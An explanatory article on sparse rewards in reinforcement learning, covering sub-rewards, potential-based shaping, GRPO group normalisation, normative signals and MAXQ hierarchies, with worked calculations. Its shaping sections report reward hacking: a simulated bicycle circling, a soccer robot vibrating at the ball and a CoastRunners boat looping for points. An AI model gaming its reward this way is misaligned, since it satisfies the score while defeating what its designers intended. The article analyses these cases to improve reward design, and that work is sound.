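# Sparse rewards, sub-rewards and added normative signals in reinforcement learning

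## What sparse rewards are and why they are common

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a numerical score for its behaviour. A reward is sparse when it is zero, or some constant base value, on almost every step, so the program acts for long stretches with no feedback on how well it is doing. Designers often respond by dividing the task into components and giving a smaller reward for each one. This can speed up learning, but it can also change what the program learns to do. Some designers also add a separate score for whether an action conforms to social norms. The effect of that score depends a good deal on how often the task gives rewards and what it gives them for.

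### A robot that stamps forms

*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a post office robot whose job is to stamp forms. The program that controls the robot is the agent. The environment is everything the agent interacts with, such as the rooms, forms and customers. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state (where the robot stands, what it carries, which forms still lack a stamp), and picks an action, such as walking to the next room or applying the stamp. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which may be zero. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode.

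The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. In many current systems the policy assigns a probability to every available action, and learning consists of raising some of these probabilities and lowering others. The aim is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most formulations discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

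G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

An optimal policy is one that earns the highest expected return.

Suppose the robot has three forms to stamp, each form takes four steps (two of walking, one to pick it up, one to stamp it), and the only reward is 1 point for finishing. With γ = 0.9, a robot that finishes in twelve steps earns a return of 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31, and one that takes twenty steps earns about 0.14. Discounting favours short routes even though the reward does not depend on speed. It also shrinks distant rewards. If the point comes on the hundredth step, its value at the start of the episode is about 0.00003 with γ = 0.9 and about 0.37 with γ = 0.99, which is why designers of long tasks usually set γ close to 1.

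### Reasons for sparsity

The standard example of a sparse task is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player can take many actions without meeting a reward (*Learning to Play*, 2026). In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) measure sparsity by the share of a task's possible transitions that give more than the base reward. The base reward need not be zero. In tasks with an explicit target, such as holding a chemical process at a set point, a common scheme gives 0 when the system is within a small tolerance of the target and −1 on every other step, according to the *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025). An agent that never reaches the target receives −1 on every step, which is no more informative than receiving zero every time.

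One reason for sparse rewards is that success is easier to check than progress. A short program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, but grading a half-finished derivation requires a judge who can follow it. Much of the reinforcement learning that developers now apply to language models uses checks like this. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual form of the reward, which is 1 if a checking program finds the model's answer equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards for keeping to a prescribed format and for correct answers, which it verified by matching the answer or running the code.

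In other tasks, the quantity that matters exists only at the end. A chess game has no result until it is over. *Learning-Guided Sparsification of Dynamic Graphs in Robotic Exploration* (2026) is about a robot that maps an unknown building. The main measure of the robot's performance is the share of the building it has covered when time runs out, regardless of how early it covered most of that share. The designer of such a task has to invent any score for an intermediate step.

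Inventing such scores is risky because partial credit is easy to specify wrongly. If a chess program earns points for capturing pieces, it may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. This is called reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. The process-engineering *Survey and Tutorial* warns that extra rewards can also create artificial local optima, where no small change improves the agent's behaviour although a better policy exists. An agent learns slowly from a reward for final success alone, but some designers choose such a reward because it leaves less room for this kind of mistake.

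Finally, longer tasks contain more unrewarded steps. With a single reward at the end, the three-form episode has eleven steps without reward, and a thousand-step episode has 999. A language model, for example, writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token counts as an action. Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *DeepSeekMath* that usually only the last token receives a score. They capped answers at 1,024 tokens, so one score could be the only feedback on up to 1,024 actions.

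### Exploration and credit assignment

Sparse rewards cause two difficulties that are easy to confuse. The agent must first find a reward, which is the problem of exploration. It must then work out which of its earlier actions caused the reward, which is the problem of credit assignment.

An agent that starts with no knowledge of the task explores more or less at random. A common method, ε-greedy selection, usually takes the action that currently looks best but takes a random one with a small probability ε. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such a method is unlikely to find a long, specific path to the reward in a reasonable time, and that the agent may settle into familiar behaviour that earns nothing. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. Some tasks are harder still because the right first move looks wrong.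 In the mountain car problem, a car with a weak engine can reach the top of a hill only by first driving up the opposite slope to gain momentum. It receives the same negative reward on every step until it reaches the top, so it has no information about the goal before then.

Once the agent has found a reward, it has to work out which of its steps led to it, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose the post office robot wanders for 400 steps and happens to stamp all three forms on the way. It receives one reward, with no indication of which dozen steps mattered. Many algorithms handle this by estimating each state's value, which is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards. In the simplest version, the agent adjusts the estimate after each step towards the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The first success then changes only the estimate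 for the last state before the reward. The second success carries the information one state further back, so on a twelve-step route it takes twelve successes to reach the starting state. Other methods spread each reward over many earlier states at once, which is faster but also gives credit to steps that did nothing. *SpikeCredit* (2026) still describes sparse rewards as a fundamental challenge, particularly in long control tasks, because the weak signal impedes exploration and the learning algorithm has to carry information across long stretches of time.

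The two problems can occur separately. The building-mapping robot always covers some ground, so it has a result to learn from after every episode. Its difficulty was credit assignment. The learned model affected the robot's movement only indirectly, by pruning the graph of places the robot used for planning, and the effect on final coverage appeared many decisions later. The researchers added small intermediate rewards for the knowledge gained from each pruning decision. According to *Learning-Guided Sparsification of Dynamic Graphs in Robotic Exploration*, this only partly solved the problem but was critical in getting the model to learn a value function. By contrast, better credit assignment would not help an agent that has never seen a reward.

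### The arithmetic of a lock

A combination lock shows how much it can matter where rewards are placed. The lock requires ten choices, each among four options, and only one of the 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences opens it. An agent that is rewarded only when the lock opens, and that chooses a sequence at random on each attempt, needs 1,048,576 attempts on average. At one attempt per second, this takes about twelve days.

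Now suppose that every correct choice earns a sub-reward. The agent can guess at one position until the sub-reward comes, keep that option, and go on to the next position. Each guess has one chance in four of being right, so a position takes four attempts on average, and ten positions take 40 attempts, or forty seconds. An eleventh choice would multiply the search with a terminal reward by four, to more than four million attempts, while the search with sub-rewards would grow from 40 attempts to 44.

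The figures depend on several assumptions:

- The combination never changes, the agent starts without any hint, and it guesses uniformly at random without ruling out options that have already failed. An agent that did rule them out would need about 524,000 attempts with the terminal reward and 25 with sub-rewards.
- The agent uses only the sub-reward for the position it is working on. If it guessed at all unsolved positions in parallel and read every sub-reward, it would need about eleven attempts.
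- Each sub-reward is immediate and free of error, it identifies the position it belongs to, and the right option at one position does not depend on the options at the others.
- The agent keeps what it has learned. A neural network may lose an earlier skill while it learns a later one, an effect called catastrophic forgetting, and then the count of 40 no longer holds.

Above all, every sub-reward in the lock example marks real progress by definition, which few real tasks guarantee. The example also makes the terminal reward look worse than it often is, because it assumes an agent that knows nothing. An agent that already picks the right option nine times in ten at each position opens the lock in about three attempts on average, so it receives the terminal reward often enough to learn from it. A language model trained on a large body of text before reinforcement learning may be in roughly this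 situation on moderately difficult problems.

### Three ways of paying for the same task

The designer of the post office robot could reward it for the three stamps in at least three ways. The table shows them for a robot that makes no mistakes and finishes in twelve steps.

| Scheme | What earns reward | Discounted return (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward only | 1 point when the third form has its stamp (step 12) | 0.31 |
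| Sub-rewards for components | One third of a point for each stamp (steps 4, 8 and 12) | 0.51 |
| Shaping reward on every step | 1 point at step 12, plus 0.05 for each step that advances the work and minus 0.05 for each step that does not | 0.67 |

The robot behaves the same way in all three rows, so the higher returns do not mean better work. The schemes should be compared by how they rank different courses of action. Suppose a robot stamps two forms but never gets to the last one, perhaps because that form is in a room that is hard to reach. With a terminal reward, its return is zero. With sub-rewards, its return is about 0.40, roughly four fifths of the return for the complete job. The sub-rewards make stamping the first two forms much easier to learn, but they also make an incomplete job fairly rewarding.

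Sub-rewards require a decomposition of the task into components, and somebody has to decide which components to reward. The shaping reward in the last row is more demanding, because the designer has to judge every step. It helps with exploration from the first move, but if the judgement is wrong anywhere, the agent will learn the error along with the task. A restricted form called potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, though Molinghen and Lenaerts caution that it relies on task-specific knowledge and can be very hard to put into practice. They also list two other kinds of remedy. Exploration bonuses reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, whether or not these have anything to do with the task. Hierarchical methods use one policy to select subgoals and another to pursue them.

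### The normative signal

All the rewards described so far are part of the task reward, which is everything an agent earns for doing its job, whether at the end or along the way. Al Nahian and colleagues separate this from a normative signal, which scores how well an action conforms to the norms of a given society. In their simulated post office, ten forms are scattered around, and a robot clerk earns a small reward each time it stamps a form that counts towards the task and a larger one for completing the scenario. The clerk can also help customers or coworkers, but this is not part of its job and earns no task reward. Each time it helps someone, one randomly chosen form stops giving a reward, which represents lost working time. An agent that learns from the task reward alone therefore has good reason to ignore the customers.

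A normative signal can resemble a shaping reward because both may assign a number to every action, but their purposes differ. A designer adds a shaping reward so that the agent learns the task sooner, and can test whether it worked by counting completed tasks. Helping a customer, for example, does not get forms stamped, so a designer who adds a normative signal may accept fewer stamped forms in exchange for better conduct. The task result also does not show whether the normative signal is right. Norms differ between groups, and the researchers took theirs from a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, which had learned from a children's comic strip about good and bad manners in one society.

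Adding the two scores together is the obvious way to use both, but the result is sensitive to their relative sizes, as the three-form robot shows. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for finishing, as in the first row of the table, and 0.1 in normative reward for each step it spends helping a customer. The episode ends when the last form is stamped or after fifty steps. With γ = 0.9, helping customers for all fifty steps returns about 0.99, while going straight to the forms returns 0.31, and the best policy never finishes the forms. If each helpful step earns 0.01 instead, the best policy goes straight to the forms and helps nobody. Al Nahian and colleagues also report that a sum of rewards is hard to tune and that the resulting compromise may neither follow the norms nor complete the task. They favour policy shaping, which leaves the reward unchanged and uses the second score to re-weight the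 agent's action choices at each step.

### Advantage and group normalisation

The algorithm has to turn whatever rewards the designer chooses into changes in the policy. A raw reward is a poor guide for this, because a score of 0.5 is good if the agent usually gets 0.1 but bad if it usually gets 0.9. Many algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is how much better an action or an attempt did than expected. A positive advantage makes the actions involved more probable, a negative one makes them less probable, and the size of the advantage determines the size of the change.

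The expected result has to come from somewhere. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, trains a second network, the critic, to predict it. For a language model the critic is typically about as large as the model itself, and when only the last token receives a score, it is hard to train a critic that predicts well at every token. Shao and colleagues removed the critic. Their method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same question several times and uses the average reward of the group as the expected result. For G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

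Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean. This calculation is group normalisation.

If one of four attempts succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the success and 0.0625 for each failure. They total 0.75 and average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 ≈ 0.433. The successful attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each failed attempt gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The four advantages add up to zero. Some implementations divide the total of 0.75 by three instead of four, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice, group size and reward diversity among the things that affect the estimate.

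This formula gives rare successes large advantages. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a single success among 64 would have an advantage of about 7.9, and each failure about −0.13. This helps explain why *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) credits the normalisation with keeping the learning signal reliable even when rewards are sparse. Normalisation cannot replace exploration, however, because a group in which every attempt fails has no differences in reward to learn from.

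Group normalisation also leaves much of the credit assignment problem unsolved. When the only reward comes at the end, GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Training on a correct answer that contains a pointless detour therefore makes the detour more probable too, and training on a wrong answer with nine sound steps and one mistake makes all ten steps less probable. These errors partly cancel over many groups because sound steps appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, but this takes a large number of attempts.

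## A simulated bicycle that rode in circles, and rewards that leave the goal unchanged

Reinforcement learning took the word shaping from behavioural psychology, where a trainer rewards an animal for small steps towards a behaviour that it would never show all at once. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers by rewarding it for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and then for bringing them. The trainer can watch the dog and adjust the reward along the way, but the designer of a reinforcement learning agent usually fixes the extra reward in advance. The agent then has thousands of episodes in which it can find ways to earn that reward that the designer did not intend. In a well-known example, a simulated bicycle rode in circles.

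### The bicycle

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), the goal was 1,000 metres from the start, and they used one neural network for balance and another for steering. They considered balancing learned once the bicycle stayed up for 1,000 seconds. Their algorithm, Sarsa(λ), estimates the value of each action in each state and passes part of every reward back to the steps just before it. But an agent that steers at random is unlikely to ride a kilometre in the right direction, so at first it has no reward to pass back.

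In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm therefore rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. They reported, in a passage that Klassen (2016) reproduces in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that the agent kept circling its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, a bicycle comes about 40 metres closer to a distant goal on one half and moves about 40 metres away on the other. The agent collected its reward on the first half, lost nothing on the second, and could then start again. Randløv and Alstrøm themselves pointed out that their reward function rewarded the circling.

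In Parr's retelling, the designer adds a reward for balancing, and the agent rides in circles because the balancing rewards add up and turning towards the goal risks a fall. Such a reward could plausibly produce the same behaviour, but the original experiment rewarded progress towards the goal.

### A soccer robot and a racing boat

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced several well-known failures of this kind to a common cause. One involved a robot that plays soccer. The natural reward is for scoring goals, but a beginner almost never scores, so the designers added a reward for getting to the ball. As Parr describes it, the robot learned to "vibrate" at the ball, touching it over and over, and never tried to score.

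OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar result in CoastRunners, a video game about boat racing. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and does not directly reward progress around it. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

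DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. This treats finishing the race as the real task reward and the targets as an addition to it. In OpenAI's account, the score was the reward, and there was no separate reward for winning the race. The difference matters because potential-based shaping, the remedy that Ng and colleagues proposed, preserves the goal already in the task reward but cannot supply one that the designer left out. OpenAI's suggestions are better suited to a missing goal. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the course, or people could rate its episodes.

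### Why circling was the best policy

The bicycle agent had learned its task well, as a small calculation can show. Suppose a goal worth 10 lies ten steps away. The agent can also ride a loop that returns to the starting point every four steps and pays 0.5 on the fourth step of each round. With γ = 0.99, and with discounting from the first step onwards, riding straight to the goal returns

10 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.04

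Riding the loop forever returns

0.5 × (0.99⁴ + 0.99⁸ + 0.99¹² + …) = 0.5 × 0.99⁴ / (1 − 0.99⁴) ≈ 12.19

(In the post office example, discounting began with the second step. Starting one step earlier multiplies both returns by 0.99 and does not affect which is larger.)

An agent that rides to the goal has therefore found the worse policy, and a better learning algorithm would find the loop more reliably. A designer can easily overlook this because 0.5 seems small next to 10, but the agent collects the 10 only once. The total reward from looping exceeds the reward from riding to the goal after 34 rounds, or 136 steps.

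Ending the episode after 100 steps would not solve the problem either. If the agent can tell how much time remains, its best plan is to ride the loop 22 times and then go to the goal, for a return of about 10.89. Raising the value of the goal above 13.48 would make the direct route best, as would lowering γ below about 0.986. However, a designer who does not know about the loop cannot work out these thresholds.

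The calculation leaves out the extra reward that the simulated bicycle also received on the straight route. To include it, suppose that each step towards the goal gives an extra reward of 0.5, and that two steps of the loop lead towards the goal and the other two lead away.

| Extra reward | Straight to the goal | Circling forever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.04 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the fourth step of each loop | 9.04 | 12.19 |
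| 0.5 for each step towards the goal | 13.78 | 25.00 |
| 0.5 for each step towards the goal, −0.5 for each step away | 13.78 | 0.50 |

In the third row, which resembles the bicycle experiment, circling scores highest by a wide margin. Adding the missing penalty in the last row makes the straight route best again. Circling still earns a little because each round begins with the two rewarded steps, and discounting makes the later penalties count slightly less.

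### Rewarding the difference in potential

Ng and colleagues turned the idea of a matching penalty into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be an estimate of how close the agent is to finishing. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential works like height on a hill. The agent gains reward as it climbs and loses the same amount as it descends, so a round trip adds no net reward. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) formalizes the resemblance to potentials in physics.

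According to the theorem, every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. To see why, consider an episode of three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, with discounting from the second step onwards. The extra rewards contribute:

- step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- step 2, discounted once: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- step 3, discounted twice: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

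The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. A sum that collapses in this way is a telescoping sum. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, carries out the same steps for an episode of any length N. If U is the return without shaping, the return with shaping is

U_Φ = U + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

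The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because it has not yet acted when the episode begins. The term γᴺΦ(s_N) is zero if the final state has a potential of zero. In an endless task with γ below 1, the term approaches zero if the potential is bounded. In both cases, shaping subtracts the same amount from the return of every policy that starts in s₀, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen notes that a nearly optimal policy therefore remains nearly optimal.

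Klassen presents a second proof, which covers every state and makes the role of chance explicit. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which E stands for the average over the possible next states and R for the task reward:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the brackets, gives

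Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the task with shaping, and its solution is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change.

### The loop with a potential

The bicycle can now have a potential of 0.5 for every step by which it is closer to the goal than at the start. The starting point has a potential of 0, the last position before the goal has 4.5, and the goal itself has 0 because the episode ends there. One round of the loop goes as follows:

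| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Extra reward | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (towards the goal) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.490 |
| 2 (towards the goal) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.490 | 0.480 |
| 3 (away) | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.505 | −0.490 |
| 4 (away) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.500 | −0.480 |

The discounted rewards add up to zero, so circling forever returns nothing.

On the straight route, the agent receives 0.495 for its first step and slightly less for each further step, down to 0.455 for the ninth. On the tenth step, it loses the 4.5 of potential it has built up but receives 10 for reaching the goal, which leaves 5.5. The extra rewards again cancel, so the total return is 9.04, the same as without shaping. But the agent gets useful feedback from its first step, which is what the designers of the bicycle wanted.

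### What "necessary" means

Ng and colleagues proved that the potential-based form is both sufficient and necessary to guarantee that the optimal policy stays unchanged. Other extra rewards can still leave it unchanged in a particular task. A bonus that the agent can collect on every round of the loop is not potential-based, but if it is 0.1 instead of 0.5, circling returns about 2.44 and the goal is still the better choice at 9.04.

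A shaping reward must be potential-based to guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same in every possible environment. As Parr puts the result, any shaping reward that is not potential-based changes the optimal policy in some task. The bonus of 0.1 does so when the goal is 150 steps away instead of ten, because riding to it then returns about 2.21 and circling is better again. Jenner and colleagues similarly describe the guarantee as holding "under arbitrary transition dynamics", meaning whatever the rules by which actions lead from one state to the next.

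A designer who knows the environment well can therefore use other kinds of extra reward safely. The theorem is most useful to a designer who does not know the environment well. This is the common case, because a designer who knew exactly how every action turned out could often compute a good policy directly.

### Where episodes end

The term γᴺΦ(s_N) left over from the telescoping sum can undo the guarantee. Grześ gives an example with two final states. The first has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no task reward but a potential of 1,000. If the agent starts next to both in a state with potential 0, entering the first gives a total reward of 100 + 10γ and entering the second gives 1,000γ. The agent therefore prefers the second state, despite its lack of task reward, whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1, which includes practically every value designers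 use.

Grześ had earlier proposed giving no extra reward on the last step. This does not work, because the states just before the end may also differ in potential, and the agent would keep whatever it had gained by reaching them. The solution is to set the final state's potential to zero and still give the extra reward for entering it. The agent then loses everything it has built up, or regains that amount if its potential was negative.

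The same rule applies when a time limit cuts an episode short. The state the agent is in at that moment counts as final and needs a potential of zero, although it keeps its normal potential in other episodes. Designers can easily get this wrong because they may think of the potential as a fixed property of each state.

### Starting values and the scale of rewards

The theorem covers only which policies are optimal, not how soon the agent will find one or how good its policy will be if training stops early. A misleading potential sends the agent in the wrong direction, and Parr warns that it can slow learning and waste exploration, although the optimal policy remains the same.

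Many algorithms keep an estimate of the value of each action in each state, starting from an arbitrary number. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s). A potential is thus equivalent to a set of first guesses, which save time if they are good but have to be unlearned if they are bad. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, though a designer who knew these values would already have solved the task. With this potential, the best action in every state earns an average shaped reward (task reward plus extra reward) of exactly zero, and every other action earns less.

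Müller and Kudenko (2025) found in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that even the ideal potential can fail in practice. Their agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid from one corner to the opposite one, with the optimal values as its potential. When all its estimates began at 1 or at −1, it did not settle on a good policy within 100,000 training steps. It learned quickly when they began at 0, but took a long time to become stable. Starting them just 0.01 away from 0 removed this delay.

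The cause lies in the first update. The algorithm in this experiment, Q-learning, moves the estimate for an action towards the shaped reward R′ plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. At the beginning all estimates equal the same number Q₀, so the estimate for an action rises only if

R′ + γQ₀ > Q₀, or R′ > (1 − γ)Q₀

Suppose γ = 0.95. If Q₀ is 1, a step's reward must exceed 0.05 to raise the agent's estimate of that action. With the optimal values as the potential, no step's reward exceeds zero, so the agent at first lowers its estimate of every action it tries and has to try them all, possibly many times. If Q₀ is −1, even a reward of −0.04 raises the estimate, and the agent may keep repeating the first mediocre action it tries. The task reward has a similar effect. Many designers subtract 1 point per step to encourage speed, and if Q₀ is 0, the extra reward for a good step then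 has to exceed 1 before the agent favours it.

Müller and Kudenko show that multiplying the potential by a large factor can get around this only within narrow limits. The agent loses its potential when the episode ends, so a very large potential gives the final step into the goal a negative reward. If the bicycle's potential were three times as large, the reward for that step would be 10 − 13.5 = −3.5. When the goal gives a reward of 1 and all other steps give 0, the highest and lowest potential can differ by at most 1.

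They propose adding a constant c to the potential of every state except final ones. This changes the extra reward on each ordinary step by −(1 − γ)c, so with γ = 0.95, a constant of −20 offsets a penalty of 1 per step. But final states keep a potential of zero, so the agent gains 20 points whenever an episode ends, for whatever reason. In a grid experiment with a penalty of 1 per step and a limit of 250 steps per episode, some runs learned the route very quickly. Others kept returning to an ordinary square where the time limit had once ended an episode. When only the goal gave a reward, for each of the three starting values they tried, only the matching shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 training steps.

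The method also worked with neural networks on two standard test problems. In mountain car, where the agent loses 1 point per step, the researchers used the car's speed as its potential. The agent solved the task reliably with only two of the shifts they tried, and did best with the one that offset the penalty per step. In cart pole, the agent moves a cart from side to side to balance a pole and earns 1 point for every step that the pole stays up. Here a constant c of zero or more led to faster learning than no shaping, while a negative constant left performance close to zero. These are small problems, with ten training runs for each setting, but they show that leaving the optimal policy unchanged does not ensure that an agent will learn well, since the optimal policy was the same for the agents that failed and the agents that succeeded.

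A potential can even penalise progress. In the bicycle example, each step towards the goal earns 0.005 less than the one before. On a route of more than a hundred steps, the agent would eventually lose reward by moving closer, although its total return would still be correct. Müller and Kudenko avoid this with a potential that grows exponentially as the agent approaches the goal.

There is less evidence from larger systems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most earlier studies used grid worlds or systems with few variables. It compares potential-based and ordinary shaping on a simulated humanoid robot that learns to run. The potential-based rewards sped up learning only marginally, but they were much less sensitive to changes in their scale, which made them easier to tune. Easier tuning may matter more than faster learning to a designer who would otherwise spend weeks adjusting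 the relative size of a dozen reward terms.

### Subgoals as a potential

A potential can also reward the completion of components, as sub-rewards do. Klassen describes an example from the work of Ng and colleagues in which the agent has to pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to a goal. The state has to record how many flags the agent has collected, since otherwise the potential could not depend on it. If n is this number and t is an estimate of how many steps the whole task takes, the potential is

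Φ = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t

The task has five parts, the four flags and the goal, and the formula assumes that each takes a fifth of the time. An agent with n flags has 5 − n parts left, and the formula subtracts another 0.5 because the agent is on average halfway through the current part. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag, reaching −4 when only the goal remains. This example has no discounting, so the agent earns 8 extra points for each flag and none between flags. It earns the last 4 when it enters the goal, where the potential is zero.

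The post office robot could have a potential of one third for each form it has stamped, in addition to its terminal reward of 1 point. With γ = 0.9, the first stamp earns an extra 0.30. If the robot stamps a second form and then stops working, it loses 0.067 on every further step, because discounting reduces the value of a potential that stays the same. In the long run, these losses cancel the gains from the two stamps. With plain sub-rewards, the same incomplete job had a return of about 0.40.

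Despite this advantage, many practitioners still use plain sub-rewards, for several good reasons. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that work in robotics has relied mostly on ordinary shaping, although Parr writes that everybody changed how they do shaping after the 1999 paper.

Designers may want an agent to keep partial credit even if it never finishes the task. Two stamped forms, for example, may be worth something to the post office even if the third is never stamped. The sub-rewards then belong in the task reward, and expressing them as a potential would cancel a preference that the designer has.

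Many sub-rewards also cannot produce a loop, because the agent can collect each of them only once. For example, the robot cannot earn a second reward by stamping the same form again. The agent may still collect the easy sub-rewards and then idle. A bonus for good conduct needs more care if the agent can earn it repeatedly, because the loop calculation then applies.

For subgoals that the agent cannot undo, the practical difference may also be small. Parr mentions that people sometimes leave out the discount and reward Φ(s′) − Φ(s). For the post office robot, this gives one third of a point for each stamp and nothing on other steps, which is the same as the plain sub-reward. The plain version lacks the gradual loss while the robot idles and the deduction at the end of the episode. If γ is close to 1, the gradual loss is slight and most of the protection comes from the deduction.

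Some algorithms gain nothing from a potential. In the basic form of group normalisation, for example, all attempts begin in the same state, and a correct potential is zero at the end of each. Without discounting, the extra rewards therefore add the same amount, −Φ(s₀), to every total. Subtracting the group's mean removes this amount, so the advantages are the same as without shaping. Plain sub-rewards still affect the advantages because they give a higher total to an attempt that completed more components.

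## A simulated taxi and other agents that learn each subtask separately

The examples so far added all sub-rewards into a single total. The post office robot earned a third of a point for each stamp, and one algorithm learned from the sum. A designer can instead give each component of the task its own learner, with its own reward and value estimates. Each learner then has a simpler problem than the whole task, but learners that do well on their own components can still do badly together.

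### The taxi

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) explains its method, MAXQ, with a simulated taxi. The taxi drives on a five-by-five grid with four stops. In each episode, a passenger waits at a random stop and wants to go to a random stop. The taxi can move in four directions, pick up the passenger or put the passenger down. It loses 1 point for every action, gains 20 for a delivery and loses 10 for trying to pick up or put down in the wrong place. The task has 500 states because the taxi can be on any of 25 squares, the passenger can be at any of the four stops or in the taxi, and there are four possible destinations.

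The designer divides the job into subtasks that work like subroutines. The whole job, Root, consists of Get (drive to the passenger and pick them up) and Put (drive to the destination and drop them off). Both use a third subtask, Navigate, which drives to a given stop. Each subtask has its own policy and ends when it reaches its subgoal. It can use only the actions the designer allows, so Navigate cannot pick anyone up.

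MAXQ splits the value estimates in the same way. For a subtask i that starts a smaller subtask or action a in state s, the value is

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V is the expected reward while a is running, and C is the expected reward from the end of a to the end of i. In Dietterich's example, the taxi is one move from the passenger, and the drive to the destination then takes seven moves. With the pickup and the putdown, the job costs 10 points and earns 20, so the state is worth 10. MAXQ builds this value from four numbers:

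- −1 for the first move
- 0 for the rest of Navigate, because the taxi has arrived
- −1 for the rest of Get, which is the pickup
- 12 for the rest of the job, which is 20 points minus eight actions

Only the last number depends on the passenger's destination, so the other estimates can leave it out. Navigate depends only on the taxi's square and the target stop, which gives 100 combinations instead of 500. Get and Put also both use what the taxi learns about driving to a stop. In three test domains, MAXQ learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning when its subtasks left out irrelevant information. Without this simplification, it did about as well as, or worse than, an earlier hierarchical algorithm, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the simplification.

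### The room with two doors

A hierarchy limits the policies that an agent can learn, and the best policy for the task may not be among them. Dietterich therefore uses two weaker standards. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest return of all policies that fit the hierarchy. MAXQ guarantees only the other standard, recursive optimality, which requires each subtask's policy to be the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

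In his example of the difference, a robot starts in the left of two rooms and has to reach a goal in the right one. Each move loses the robot 1 point. The subtask Exit ends when the robot leaves the left room through either of two doors, and the subtask GotoGoal takes it from there to the goal. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower door. Those moves don't count when the robot learns Exit, so the best policy for Exit is to use the nearest door.

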